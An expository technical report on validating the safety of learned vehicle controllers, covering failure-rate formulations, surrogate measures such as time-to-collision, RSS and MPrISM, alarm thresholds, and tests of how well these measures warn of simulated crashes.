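# Safety Validation of Learned Controllers: Surrogate Measures, Failure Rates and Trajectory Verification

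## What an outside evaluator can see and what counts as a violation

Safety validation tests whether a machine that acts in the physical world, such as a car, an aircraft or a robot, meets its safety requirements in the conditions it will encounter. A learned controller is a trained control policy, usually a neural network, that maps what the system observes to an action. It makes validation harder because nobody wrote down its rules for an evaluator to read. Engineers call a system a black box when its internals are unknown or too complex to reason about, and they judge it by its inputs and outputs.

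### A car that follows another car

When one car follows another along a single lane, the state of the system consists of the gap between the cars, the follower's speed and the lead car's speed. Once a second, the follower's controller receives these numbers and outputs an acceleration. The acceleration changes the follower's speed, which changes the gap, and the new gap goes back into the controller. This repeated interaction between the controller and the physical system is called the closed loop. A trajectory is the sequence of states the system passes through, and a recorded run is a logged trajectory.

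Suppose training has produced a controller that brakes at 4 m/s² during any second that begins with the lead car slower than the follower, and otherwise holds its speed. (A real network would be much messier.) The cars start 20 m apart, both at 20 m/s. The lead car brakes at 4 m/s² for three seconds and then holds its speed. If the gap changes each second by the difference between the two speeds at the start of that second, the trajectory is this:

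| Second | Gap (m) | Follower (m/s) | Lead car (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 16 |
| 2 | 16 | 16 | 12 |
| 3 | 12 | 12 | 8 |
| 4 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 5 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

The follower reacts a second late, and the gap shrinks by 4 m for each second the lead car brakes. The cars do not touch, but if the requirement is that the gap never falls below 10 m, the run breaks it at second 4. In this report, a violation is a trajectory that breaks a stated safety requirement, whether or not it ends in a collision. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) gives the requirement that two aircraft never come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same time, and aircraft that break it can still land safely.

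The requirement applies to the whole loop. Braking at 4 m/s² is sensible at second 3, but the violation still follows, so an evaluator who checked only individual controller outputs would miss it. Checking only individual states can also mislead. *ROVER* (Sakano, An et al., 2025) points out that a robot that oscillates or drifts slowly towards failure may be in a safe state at each moment while violating a requirement that covers a stretch of time.

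### Requirements that one run can refute

Verification checks whether a system meets a rule such as the 10 m gap, and validation checks whether it does what people need where they will use it. NASA's systems engineering handbook describes these as checking whether "the product was done right" and whether "the right product was done", and warns that a system sometimes passes verification and then fails validation. For example, the following car could stay 10 m from the lead car in every run and still be dangerous if nobody wrote a rule about motorcycles cutting in from the next lane.

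The literature uses the term "verification" loosely. Corso and colleagues reserve "formal verification" for a proof that covers all disturbances, and use "validation" for tests of full prototypes in simulated operation. Sakano and colleagues call their scoring of observed runs "black-box verification", although it proves nothing about unobserved runs.

The form of a requirement determines what evidence can refute it. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) gave the standard definitions for computer programs, in which a safety requirement forbids some bad thing. If a run breaks the requirement, the bad thing happens at an identifiable point, and no continuation from that point can repair the run. The run in the table above reaches such a point at second 4, so it alone refutes the claim that the controller always keeps 10 m.

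A liveness requirement is that something good eventually happens, for instance that the follower eventually reaches its exit. An unfinished run cannot show a violation, because the follower might still arrive later. Formally, every finite beginning of a run has some continuation that satisfies the requirement. To show that a system violates the requirement, an evaluator needs an argument that the good thing can never happen.

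Alpern and Schneider also proved that every requirement is the combination of a safety requirement and a liveness requirement. Evaluators need some of each, because a car that parks and never moves again will keep its distance from a lead car that drives away. They usually add a deadline to the liveness requirement so that a single run can refute it. Corso and colleagues give the example that a vehicle must come within 10 feet of its goal at some point in the next 100 seconds. This resembles a liveness requirement, but it is violated at an identifiable point, when the 100 seconds run out without the vehicle having come that close.

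### Four levels of access

An evaluator who has only recorded runs can measure how close the cars came, check each run against a requirement and count the violations, but cannot determine what would have happened if the lead car had braked for two seconds longer. Sakano and colleagues built their method for a regulator in roughly this position, who receives runs from a policy but does not inspect the policy itself. They tested it on 100 runs of one trained driver in a racing game and on a small wheeled robot. They say the method does not address rare events or how well the runs cover the possible conditions.

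Outsiders often get less than a full log. Since 2021, the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, has required the companies named in its Standing General Order to report crashes in which an automated driving system was in use. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* objects that companies may claim as confidential the software version, whether the car was within its intended operating conditions, and the narrative of the crash. An outsider can hardly reconstruct the trajectory without the narrative, and cannot be sure which controller was driving without the software version.

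At the next level, the evaluator can run the whole system in a simulator and choose the conditions, for example to test what happens under five seconds of braking. Even very limited access of this kind can be useful. The Stanford AI Lab describes work by Lee and colleagues on an aircraft collision avoidance system in which the testers had no access to the simulator's state. They could set only the seed of its random number generator, but still found failures. A company that wants to expose nothing about its product may prefer this arrangement. The evaluator's findings hold for the simulator, and apply to the road only as far as the simulator resembles real driving.

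Query access means the evaluator can run the controller by itself on any input, without seeing its weights (the numbers the network learned in training). For the following car, the evaluator could enter a gap of 12 m with speeds of 12 and 8 m/s, read off the braking command, and then sweep the inputs to map where the controller brakes, including states that no run has visited. Each query returns only a single action, so the evaluator must supply a model of the vehicle and the traffic to produce trajectories. Sweeping is also impractical when the input is a camera image.

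An evaluator who has the network's weights can in principle reason about a whole region of inputs at once. Corso and colleagues write that, with a known model, formal methods can find a failure where one exists or prove that there is none. But a proof has to account for every possible execution, and in a common type of network each unit is either on or off, so n units can give up to 2ⁿ cases. Corso and colleagues judged that analysts could verify small networks from their weights, but that networks with millions or billions of parameters were generally too large, and that evaluators would have to treat them as black boxes even with the weights. Five years later, Sakano and colleagues still report that such techniques struggle with the scale and complexity of learned controllers. Even with a faster proof method, a proof about the closed loop would need a model of the tyres, the sensors and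 the other drivers, because the weights describe only the controller.

In practice, regulators work mostly from behaviour and documents. For example, the original text of the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), on the approval of driverless systems, requires the manufacturer to hand over descriptions, schematics and lists of input and output variables. The manufacturer retains its confidential hazard analysis, but the authority may inspect it, for example on site. The authority spot-checks the safety argument, tests selected functions on a track and observes the vehicle in real driving. The manufacturer may add simulations if it shows that their results agree with physical tests, but simulations cannot replace the physical tests that the regulation prescribes.

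Newer rules also tend to rely on behaviour. On 24 June 2026 the UN adopted the first global regulations for fully autonomous vehicles, which take effect in January 2027 (*First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN*, The Straits Times, 2026). They require audited safety management, credible test environments (including virtual ones) and continuous monitoring after deployment (UN News, 2026). In March, a co-chair of the drafting group said the drafts relied more on the manufacturer's safety management, safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests, according to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that follows vehicle regulation. In the United States, the Office of Management and Budget lists a planned NHTSA rule that would move towards objective, repeatable tests of driving behaviour. Regulators rely on behaviour partly because of commercial secrecy,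 and probably also because people can make only limited use of a large network's weights.

### The problem in symbols

Corso and colleagues give a formulation of the evaluator's problem that later work still uses. Let **x** be a sequence of disturbances, which are all the conditions that can vary between runs, such as the lead car's braking, sensor noise and the weather. A density *p*(**x**), based on expert judgement or data, describes how likely each sequence is. The system and its environment stay fixed, so the disturbances determine the trajectory, **s** = *f*(**x**). The requirement ψ is a set of acceptable trajectories, and a violation is any **x** for which *f*(**x**) ∉ ψ.

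Some controllers are themselves random. The trained driver in the racing game took different actions in each of its 100 runs, although the track never changed. Such a controller fits the scheme if **x** includes its random draws, as it in effect did when Lee and colleagues searched over seeds.

Corso and colleagues then define three tasks. Falsification looks for any counterexample:

$$\text{find } \mathbf{x} \text{ such that } f(\mathbf{x}) \notin \psi.$$

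Most-likely failure analysis looks for the counterexample that the conditions make most probable:

$$\arg\max_{\mathbf{x}} \; p(\mathbf{x}) \quad \text{such that } f(\mathbf{x}) \notin \psi.$$

Failure probability estimation asks how often violations occur when the conditions follow *p*:

$$P_{\text{fail}} = \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{x} \sim p}\big[\mathbb{1}\{f(\mathbf{x}) \notin \psi\}\big],$$

where the indicator 𝟙 is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. This last quantity is the failure rate.

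In the car example, let the only disturbance be the number of seconds for which the lead car brakes, with invented probabilities:

| Seconds of braking | Probability | Smallest gap (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.900 | 20 |
| 1 | 0.060 | 16 |
| 2 | 0.030 | 12 |
| 3 | 0.007 | 8 |
| 4 | 0.002 | 4 |
| 5 | 0.001 | 0 (contact) |

Under the 10 m requirement, braking for three, four or five seconds is a failure, and finding any one of these solves the falsification task. Braking for three seconds is the most likely failure. The failure rate is 0.007 + 0.002 + 0.001 = 0.01, ten times the collision rate of 0.001.

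Real problems need far more than six rows. If the lead car could brake, coast or accelerate in each of 20 seconds, there would be 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, possible sequences. Failures may occur only in unusual ones. The Stanford AI Lab gives the example of an adaptive cruise control system that failed only when the car in front moved in complicated ways that random sampling would rarely have produced.

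### Three kinds of answer

An evaluator can obtain a score for a single moment, a rate over a distribution of runs, or a verdict on trajectories. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) similarly distinguishes between searching for individual failures, formally certifying correctness and estimating failure probability.

Time-to-collision is one example of a score for a single moment. It is the time until two road users would collide if both kept their present speed and heading. At second 3 of the run in the first table, the gap is 12 m and the follower is closing at 4 m/s, so the score is 3 seconds. Runs with four or five seconds of braking are in the same state at second 3 and get the same score, yet one of these three runs ends with 8 m to spare and another ends in contact.

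A controller's failure rate depends on the distribution of conditions it operates in. On a road where long braking is five times as common, the same controller would have a failure rate of 5%. The European regulation requires something close to a rate when it defines unreasonable risk as a higher level of risk than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable service.

An evaluator can judge one trajectory with only its record and a precise requirement. Judging all trajectories is much harder. Six simulations would be enough in the toy example, but when the disturbances are continuous, no number of passing runs is enough. The evaluator then needs a proof, for example one that computes the reachable set, which is all the states the closed loop can reach. A single counterexample refutes a claim about all trajectories, but failing to find one does not prove the claim. *Co-simulation-Based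 Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026), which applies the formulation of Corso and colleagues to ships, therefore treats falsification as a source of counterexamples and not as proof of correctness.

Suppose a manufacturer reports that it saw no crash in 100 runs of the following car. The report doesn't give a score, since the closest approach may have been 16 m or 4 m. It also doesn't give a failure rate unless we know how the conditions were chosen, because 100 runs behind a lead car that never brakes would also be crash-free. Even if the runs follow the probabilities in the table, a batch of 100 has no crash about 90% of the time (0.999¹⁰⁰), and about 63% of batches contain at least one violation of the 10 m rule. Nor does the report give a verdict on each run, since a run without a crash may still be a violation. A crash-free batch shows only that the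 lead car never braked for five seconds.

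## Computing a surrogate measure from recorded motion

Counting crashes is the most direct way to score a controller, but crashes are too rare for this to work on a realistic amount of driving. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) estimate that human driving in the United States results in about one fatal accident per million hours. At an average of 30 miles per hour, a driverless fleet would need to drive more than 30 million miles to show that it is as safe as human drivers, and about 30 billion to show that it is a thousand times safer. In their view, the fleet would have to drive these miles again after any change to its planning software.

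Crash records also accumulate slowly. Salah, Li and Wang (2026) note in *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* that risky patterns at an intersection, such as misjudged gaps, can persist for years before they produce enough crashes to show up in the statistics. Many recordings contain no crashes, so a crash count would not distinguish drivers who tailgate from those who don't. One example is HighD, a collection of vehicle trajectories from German motorways that Singh, Weng and colleagues (2023) used in *A Diversity Analysis of Safety Metrics Comparing Vehicle Performance*.

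Evaluators use surrogate measures, computed from observed motion, as proxies for collision risk. Singh and colleagues compared 33 measures of vehicle safety, the oldest from 1967. 22 of them combine the state at one moment with an assumption about what the road users will do next. Different assumptions can lead to opposite conclusions about whether the same two cars are likely to collide.

Suppose two cars travel in the same lane at 30 m/s (108 km/h), with 12 m between the lead car's rear bumper and the follower's front bumper. The lead car can brake at 8 m/s². The follower can brake at 6 m/s², but only after a 1 s delay.

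Suppose the lead car brakes fully at time 0. For the first second the follower continues at 30 m/s, and the gap after *t* seconds is 12 − 4*t*² metres. At 1 s the gap is 8 m and the follower is closing at 8 m/s. The follower then brakes, but less hard than the lead car, and the two collide at about 1.9 s with a closing speed of nearly 10 m/s. The follower would have hit the lead car even if it had started braking at time 0, because it needs 75 m to stop and the lead car needs 56.25 m. The difference is 18.75 m, which is 6.75 m more than the initial gap of 12 m.

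### Measures that predict nothing

Some measures only describe what happened. The gap time is how long the follower's front bumper takes to reach the point where the lead car's rear bumper was. Time headway, in the definition that Singh and colleagues use, runs to the lead car's front bumper instead. At a steady follower speed *v*<sub>F</sub>, with gap *d* and a lead car of length ℓ,

$$\text{gap time} = \frac{d}{v_F}, \qquad \text{time headway} = \frac{d+\ell}{v_F}.$$

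The gap time in the example is 12/30 = 0.4 s. If the lead car is 5 m long, the headway is 0.57 s. Both are short, and neither depends on whether the lead car is holding its speed or has just begun to brake.

Post-encroachment time (PET) applies mainly to crossing paths. It is the interval between the moment the first road user leaves the shared patch of road and the moment the second one enters it:

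$$\text{PET} = t_{\text{second enters}} - t_{\text{first leaves}}.$$

If a turning car clears the patch at 4.0 s and a cyclist enters it at 5.2 s, the PET is 1.2 s. Salah and colleagues point out that the PET is known only after the event, so it cannot give advance warning. That doesn't matter to an evaluator working from recorded runs, but the same 1.2 s could come from a cyclist who rode steadily or from one who braked hard to avoid being hit. For two cars in one lane, the PET at a fixed line across the road is the gap time.

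### Everyone keeps the same speed and heading

Time-to-collision (TTC) adds the simplest possible prediction, that both road users continue exactly as they are. If *v*<sub>L</sub> is the lead car's speed,

$$\text{TTC} = \begin{cases} \dfrac{d}{v_F - v_L} & \text{if } v_F > v_L,\\[2mm] \infty & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

At time 0 the cars have equal speeds, so TTC is infinite whatever the gap between them. During the first second after the lead car starts braking, TTC is (12 − 4*t*²)/(8*t*). It is 2.75 s after half a second and falls below 1.5 s only after about 0.79 s. When the follower starts braking, TTC is 1.0 s.

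Modified TTC assumes that both cars keep their present acceleration. At the instant the lead car starts to brake, it gives √(2 × 12/8) ≈ 1.73 s, while ordinary TTC is still infinite. Modified TTC reacts sooner, but acceleration changes abruptly, and Singh and colleagues found that the safe or unsafe classifications based on it fluctuated.

Ordinary TTC also works only along the lane, so an evaluator has to decide which vehicle is the lead car. Yan, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of automated driving system safety metrics with logged vehicle trajectory data*, treat a vehicle as the lead car only if its sideways offset is below 2 m. A car about to cut in from the next lane therefore has no TTC.

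Two-dimensional versions address this. Behera, Kharrazi and colleagues (2025), in *Two-dimensional time-to-collision measures for articulated vehicles*, start from an earlier formula that computes one time along the road and another across it:

$$\text{TTC}_{\text{lon}} = \frac{s_{\text{lon}} - \ell}{\Delta v_{\text{lon}}}, \qquad \text{TTC}_{\text{lat}} = \frac{s_{\text{lat}} - w}{\Delta v_{\text{lat}}}, \qquad \text{TTC}_{2D} = \min(\text{TTC}_{\text{lon}}, \text{TTC}_{\text{lat}}).$$

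*s*<sub>lon</sub> is the distance between the two front ends, *s*<sub>lat</sub> is the distance between the cars' centre lines, *w* is the width of a car, and the Δ*v* terms are the closing speeds in each direction. The lengthwise time counts only if the cars will overlap sideways at that moment, and the sideways time counts only if they will overlap lengthwise. Otherwise the value is infinite, because the cars pass without touching.

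Suppose the second car is alongside the first, also travelling at 30 m/s, and drifts towards it at 1 m/s. If both cars are 2 m wide and their centre lines are 4 m apart, the sideways time is (4 − 2)/1 = 2 s. Ordinary TTC is infinite until they touch, because the cars have the same forward speed.

The earlier formula assumes that both vehicles point the same way, which is reasonable for a gradual lane change but not for a roundabout. Behera and colleagues rotate the lead vehicle's speed and dimensions into the follower's coordinates. For a lorry with a semitrailer, they treat the tractor and trailer separately, since the two can point in different directions. In simulated cut-ins, their measures detected 14 of 15 sideswipes, while the earlier formula detected 7. Salah and colleagues describe a more general version, which predicts the outlines of both road users and finds when they first overlap.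 One-dimensional TTC values can differ from those of the general version by roughly 20%, even when TTC is already below 1.5 s. But the evaluator needs a continuous record of each vehicle's heading and outline, which many logs lack.

### The tested car brakes or steers away

TTC gives the time left but not how hard it would be to avoid the collision. The deceleration rate to avoid a crash assumes that the lead car holds its speed and the follower brakes just hard enough. A car that closes at Δ*v* and brakes at *b* gains Δ*v*²/2*b* on the lead car before their speeds match. Setting this equal to the gap gives

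$$b_{\text{needed}} = \frac{(v_F - v_L)^2}{2d}.$$

This is zero at time 0. After 1 s it is 8²/(2 × 8) = 4 m/s², well within the follower's 6 m/s², although the collision is now 0.9 s away. The value is too low because the calculation assumes the lead car is not braking, when it still is. If the lead car keeps braking at 8 m/s², the follower needs 8 + 4 = 12 m/s². Singh and colleagues list this version separately, as the required longitudinal acceleration.

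The PEGASUS Criticality Metric, named after a German research project on automated driving, also assumes that other vehicles hold their speed and heading, but it lets the tested car steer as well as brake. At each moment it solves a small planning problem. In simplified notation, the version that Yan and colleagues use is

$$\min_{\mathbf{u}} \sum_{t} \left[ q_1 M_{\text{ahead}} + q_2 M_{\text{side}}^2 + q_3\left(\frac{a_{\text{along}}}{\mu g}\right)^2 + q_4\left(\frac{a_{\text{across}}}{\mu g}\right)^2 \right],$$

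where **u** is the tested car's sequence of actions, the *M* terms score the margins ahead and to the side at each step *t*, the *a* terms are the accelerations along and across the road, μ is the tyre friction coefficient and *g* is gravity. The *q* terms are weights. The plan must keep the car within left, right and front boundaries, which depend on where the other vehicles should be by then, and it may not demand more grip than the tyres have.

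Yan and colleagues plan 2 s ahead in 0.1 s steps. With the original settings, the weight on sideways acceleration is ten times the weight on braking, so a plan that steers hard scores as more critical than one that brakes equally hard. The evaluator can output either the total cost or the largest acceleration in the plan. Yan and colleagues use the largest acceleration and treat 8 m/s² as the alarm level.

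One second into the example, the lead car is travelling at 22 m/s and is predicted to hold that speed. A plan that only brakes then needs a deceleration of at least 4 m/s², as before. The margin terms may make the chosen plan brake somewhat harder, but the metric still relies on the same optimistic prediction about the lead car.

### Another road user does its worst

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues developed at the driver-assistance company Mobileye, replaces that optimistic assumption with a reasonable worst case. It formalises the legal duty of care, under which a driver should allow for the reasonable mistakes of others, but not for everything they could physically do. When one car follows another, the worst case is that the lead car brakes at up to *b*<sub>L</sub> while the follower accelerates at up to *a* during a response time ρ before braking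 at *b*<sub>F</sub> or more. A gap is safe if the cars would not collide in this case.

In this worst case the lead car brakes harder than the follower. Once their speeds are equal, the follower is the faster car from then on, and the gap shrinks until both have stopped. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or at the end, and it is enough to compare the two stopping distances:

$$d_{\min} = \left[ v_F\,\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_F + a\rho)^2}{2b_F} - \frac{v_L^2}{2b_L} \right]_+$$

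The brackets with a plus sign mean that a negative result counts as zero. With no acceleration during the delay, the example gives 30 + 75 − 56.25 = 48.75 m. The actual gap is only 12 m, so RSS classifies the situation as dangerous from the first moment, even though TTC is infinite. If the follower may accelerate at 3 m/s² during its delay, the required distance rises to 66 m.

When the gap becomes unsafe, the follower's acceleration may not exceed *a* during the response time, and it must then brake at *b*<sub>F</sub> or more until the gap is safe again. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car which starts from a safe gap and always responds this way will never hit the car ahead, provided the lead car brakes no harder than *b*<sub>L</sub> and does not reverse. Making *b*<sub>L</sub> infinite would remove the first condition, but the follower would then have to treat every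 car ahead as if it were standing still. In the example it would need a gap of 105 m, which they consider incompatible with normal traffic. They argue that regulators should set these parameters.

Road friction is one reason to vary the assumed braking. *VLM-CASE* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a vision-language model, which interprets images and text together, to classify the road surface from the front camera and adjust the assumed braking. Snow gets a friction coefficient of 0.2, which corresponds to about 2 m/s² of braking. If the lead car in the example could still brake at 8 m/s², the required distance would grow to about 203 m, before the extra margin the method adds for poor visibility.

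RSS assumes that the follower reacts in a fixed way. The Model Predictive Instantaneous Safety Metric (MPrISM) instead models the interaction as a contest between the vehicles and returns a time. Weng, Rao and colleagues (2020) introduced it in *Model Predictive Instantaneous Safety Metric for Evaluation of Automated Driving Systems*, partly in response to the PEGASUS metric. They object that the PEGASUS result depends heavily on the designer's choice of cost function and does not necessarily indicate how close a collision is.

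For each other road user *i* and each future step *n*, the evaluator computes

$$h_i(n) = \min_{\mathbf{u}_i} \max_{\mathbf{u}_0} \lVert \mathbf{x}_i(n) - \mathbf{x}_0(n) \rVert .$$

The other road user picks the actions **u**<sub>i</sub> that minimize its distance to the tested car, and the tested car picks the actions **u**<sub>0</sub> that maximize it. If even the tested car's best response leaves the distance at or below a collision threshold *C*, the evaluator records the time of that step. The result is the smallest such time over all road users.

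Both sides may brake, accelerate and steer within the limits of their tyres. Weng and colleagues take the acceleration limits from tests of six vehicles and allow pedestrians to move at up to 3 m/s. They approximate the motion with linear equations so that a computer can solve the problem in real time. They assume that at most one road user is hostile and all the others cooperate. Without this assumption, a car with neighbours on every side would almost always count as unsafe.

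MPrISM has no response delay, and its look-ahead is usually only 1 s. At time 0 in the example, full braking by the lead car can close the gap by at most 4 m within that second, even if the follower does nothing, so MPrISM returns no collision. With a look-ahead of 3.5 s, it would return a collision at 3.46 s if the follower could only brake.

The table gives the results at time 0 and after the lead car has braked for 1 s. For MPrISM the follower may only brake, and a collision means contact between the bumpers.

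| Measure | Other road user | Tested car | Time 0 | After 1 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap time | No assumption | No assumption | 0.4 s | 0.27 s |
| TTC | Holds speed and heading | Holds speed and heading | Infinite | 1.0 s |
| Deceleration needed | Holds speed | Brakes | 0 | 4 m/s² |
| PEGASUS plan (braking only) | Holds speed and heading | Evades at lowest cost | No braking needed | At least 4 m/s² |
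| RSS distance | Brakes fully | Brakes after a delay | 48.75 m (gap 12 m) | 74.75 m (gap 8 m) |
| MPrISM, 1 s ahead | Does its worst | Responds best, at once | No collision | 0.9 s |

A worst-case assumption can also greatly overstate the risk. Singh and colleagues show a recorded approach in which MPrISM gave a short time to collision because it assumed the lead car could brake at 6 m/s². The lead car's braking stayed below 1 m/s², and the approach ended without incident.

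### From a number to a pass or a fail

An evaluator picks a threshold θ and fails any run in which the measure crosses it. For TTC, a run passes if TTC(*t*) ≥ θ at every moment *t*. Researchers use different values of θ. Singh and colleagues use 3 s. Salah and colleagues call 1.5 s a common choice. Yan and colleagues cite earlier studies that used 1.5 s but set their own alarm at 1.0 s. In *AgentDrive*, a set of 300,000 driving scenarios written by language models, Ferrag, Lakas and Debbah (2026) class a run as unsafe below 0.5 s and as a near miss below 1.0 s. For PET, Salah and colleagues report a threshold of up to 6 s.

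In the example, the threshold determines how long before the impact the alarm comes:

| TTC threshold | Crossed at | Time left before impact |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 s | 0.46 s | 1.43 s |
| 1.5 s | 0.79 s | 1.11 s |
| 1.0 s | 1.00 s | 0.90 s |
| 0.5 s | 1.42 s | 0.47 s |

This run ends in a crash, so it fails at every threshold. If the lead car instead brakes for only 0.75 s and then holds 24 m/s, the follower, again braking after 1 s, matches its speed with 5.25 m to spare. The lowest TTC is 1.375 s, so the same run fails at a threshold of 1.5 s and passes at 1.0 s. If the lead car never brakes, the run passes at any threshold, even though the same 12 m gap would be too short to avoid a crash if the lead car made an emergency stop.

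RSS also requires this choice, because its parameters set the threshold between a safe gap and an unsafe one. Singh and colleagues used three published or adapted parameter sets, two of which other researchers had calibrated on natural driving. For two cars at 30 m/s, the three sets give required distances of about 119 m, 6 m and 49 m. The 12 m gap is safe under the second set, which assumes a response time of 0.117 s and nearly equal braking for both cars. A report that a controller "satisfies RSS" is therefore not very informative unless it includes the parameters.

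Small differences in the formula also matter. Ferrag and colleagues divide the difference between the two vehicles' positions by the closing speed, without subtracting a vehicle's length. If the positions are measured at the vehicles' centres and the cars are 5 m long, then after the first second of the example this formula gives a TTC of 1.6 s, while the true value is 1.0 s. At the moment of contact it still gives 0.51 s, so the 0.5 s threshold would never trigger a warning before the crash.

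### Reducing a run to its minimum

A run of several minutes contains thousands of TTC values, and evaluators usually keep only the lowest. Ferrag and colleagues use this minimum in a rule that labels each simulated run. A run is "unsafe" if it contains a collision, a red-light violation or a TTC below 0.5 s. Both "safe" labels require the car to have stopped at a red light, and every remaining run is "inefficient". The rule does not use the near-miss threshold of 1.0 s. The run in which the follower stopped closing with 5.25 m to spare would count as inefficient because there was no traffic light.

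The minimum leaves out how long the danger lasted. In that run TTC is below 1.5 s for only a third of a second. Compare a follower that starts 10 m behind a slower car and brakes gradually, so that TTC stays at exactly 1.375 s for five seconds. It ends up about 26 cm from the other car's bumper, and its minimum is the same. Two older measures keep this information. Time-exposed TTC adds up the time spent below the threshold, and time-integrated TTC also counts how far below it the value fell:

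$$\text{TET} = \int \mathbb{1}\{\text{TTC}(t) < \theta\}\,dt, \qquad \text{TIT} = \int \max\{\theta - \text{TTC}(t),\, 0\}\,dt.$$

The first run has a TET of 0.33 s and the second of 5 s.

The minimum TTC also leaves out speed. A car 8 m from another and closing at 8 m/s has a TTC of 1 s, and so does a car creeping into a parking space at 1 m/s with 1 m to go. The minimum also leaves out the order of events, such as whether the follower braked before or after the closest moment, so an evaluator who needs that order needs a rule that covers a span of time. Finally, a minimum can come from one bad measurement. Salah and colleagues warn that sensor noise and brief occlusions can make a real conflict look like noise, or noise look like a conflict, which is why analysts smooth the trajectories first.

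Averaging the minima over many runs hides even more information. Yang and colleagues report the average minimum TTC for several controllers in a simulator, but exclude every run in which the car left its lane, because it then no longer faces the lead car. In their test with a braking lead car on snow, one controller that relied on a vision-language model left the lane in 9 of 18 runs, yet its minimum TTC stayed above 3 s. They also report the success rate and the distance to the lane edge, which do reflect the departures.

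## Testing whether a surrogate measure warns of real collisions

When a lead car has just begun to brake, TTC can be infinite while RSS already classes the gap as dangerous. To find out which gives the better warning, an evaluator has to compare each measure with what happened next. A log records whether a run ended in a collision, but not when the car was in danger. One earlier comparison identified those moments with a hand-written rule based partly on whether the driver braked harder than 0.23 g. Yan and colleagues criticise this comparison as subjective.

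### The moment when a collision becomes unavoidable

Yan and colleagues instead look for the moment after which no manoeuvre could have prevented the collision. They replay the run and stop it at each time step. The log contains the other vehicles' later movements, so nobody has to predict them. A solver then searches for a sequence of accelerations **u**, along and across the road, that keeps the tested car clear of every other vehicle for the next 2 s. In simplified notation, the problem is

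$$\text{find } \mathbf{u} \text{ such that } \lVert \mathbf{c}_p(t) - \mathbf{c}_{i,q}(t) \rVert \ge 2\delta \text{ for all } i, p, q, t.$$

Three circles of radius δ = 1.3 m represent each vehicle. **c**<sub>p</sub>(*t*) is the centre of one of the tested car's circles at step *t*, and **c**<sub>i,q</sub>(*t*) is the centre of one of vehicle *i*'s circles. The accelerations must stay within the grip of the tyres. If the solver proves that no sequence of accelerations within this limit keeps the tested car's circles clear of the other vehicles' circles, the collision is unavoidable, and a good measure should have raised an alarm by then.

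In the previous section's example, two cars are 12 m apart and travelling at 30 m/s. The lead car brakes at 8 m/s², and the follower brakes at 6 m/s² after 1 s. We assume that cars on either side prevent the follower from steering, and that the log covers all of the lead car's braking. If the follower had started to brake at time *t* within the first second, the gap 2 s later would have been 8 − 16*t* − 4*t*² metres. This gap is zero when *t* ≈ 0.45 s, so the test marks the collision as unavoidable from then on.

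TTC is still 3.1 s at that moment. Alarms set at 1.5 s and 1.0 s go off at 0.79 s and 1.00 s, both too late. MPrISM with a 1 s look-ahead is also late, at 0.94 s. RSS classed the gap as unsafe from the start. (Braking from time 0 would still have ended in contact, but only after about 3.5 s, beyond the 2 s that the solver considers.)

The test assumes that the other vehicles would have moved exactly as logged whatever the tested car did. Its basic form doesn't require the car to stay on the road, so a swerve onto the verge counts as an escape. Because Yan and colleagues found no objective definition of a near miss, they count every alarm in a crash-free run as false.

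### Results on 5,050 runs of a learned driver

Yan and colleagues applied the test to 5,050 simulated runs of a driving policy trained by reinforcement learning. Each run covers 400 m of a straight three-lane highway, with traffic modelled on recorded human driving. Of these runs, 5,000 contain no crash and 50 contain one. To obtain the crashes efficiently, they used a simulation in which other vehicles sometimes behave adversarially. The mix of crash types matches US statistics.

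They varied the alarm threshold of TTC, the PEGASUS metric and MPrISM, and computed three rates. Recall is the share of moments needing an alarm at which the measure gave one. The false positive rate is the share of other moments at which it gave an alarm. Precision is the share of alarms that were correct. The ROC curve plots recall against the false positive rate as the threshold varies. The area under the curve is 1 for a perfect measure and 0.5 for random guessing.

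MPrISM had the largest area and the highest recall, and TTC had the smallest area. But MPrISM also gave more false alarms, so its precision was generally lower than that of the other two. The PEGASUS metric had higher recall than TTC at similar precision. Yan and colleagues suggest MPrISM for a safety guard inside a vehicle, which should miss as little as possible, and the PEGASUS metric for judging a vehicle in road tests, where precision matters more. MPrISM's higher recall may be partly due to the data, because MPrISM assumes hostile behaviour and the simulation used hostile behaviour to produce crashes.

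The researchers also examined four simulated cases in which at least one measure failed, and one real crash at a roundabout in Ann Arbor, Michigan:

| Situation | Outcome | TTC | PEGASUS | MPrISM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tested car overtakes a car in the next lane | No crash | No alarm | No alarm | False alarm |
| Another car cuts in | Crash | Missed | Missed | Alarm just in time |
| Both cars move into the same lane | Crash | Missed | Missed | Missed |
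| Another car moves into the adjacent lane | No crash | No alarm | No alarm | False alarm |
| Another car enters the roundabout without yielding | Crash | Missed | Alarm 0.5 s early | Alarm 0.7 s early |

In the cut-in, TTC gave no warning because the other car was not yet in the tested car's lane. The PEGASUS metric did account for the other car, but predicted that it would keep its heading, which would have left the tested car room to escape into the next lane. The other car actually cut in more sharply. MPrISM gave a correct warning because it assumed the other car would make the most dangerous move. The same assumption caused the two false alarms, in which MPrISM predicted that a car in the next lane would steer into the tested car.

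A second reason TTC missed the crash when both cars moved into the same lane is that the car in front was faster. MPrISM missed it because it counts a collision only when the cars' centres come within 4 m of each other. The simulated cars are 5 m long, so two cars in line touch when their centres are 5 m apart. In this case, the outlines MPrISM predicted overlapped after 0.6 s, but the centres never came within 4 m. The 4 m threshold is also too large for cars side by side, which are only 2 m wide and drive in lanes 4 m wide. Raising the threshold from 2 m to 4 m increased recall and lowered precision.

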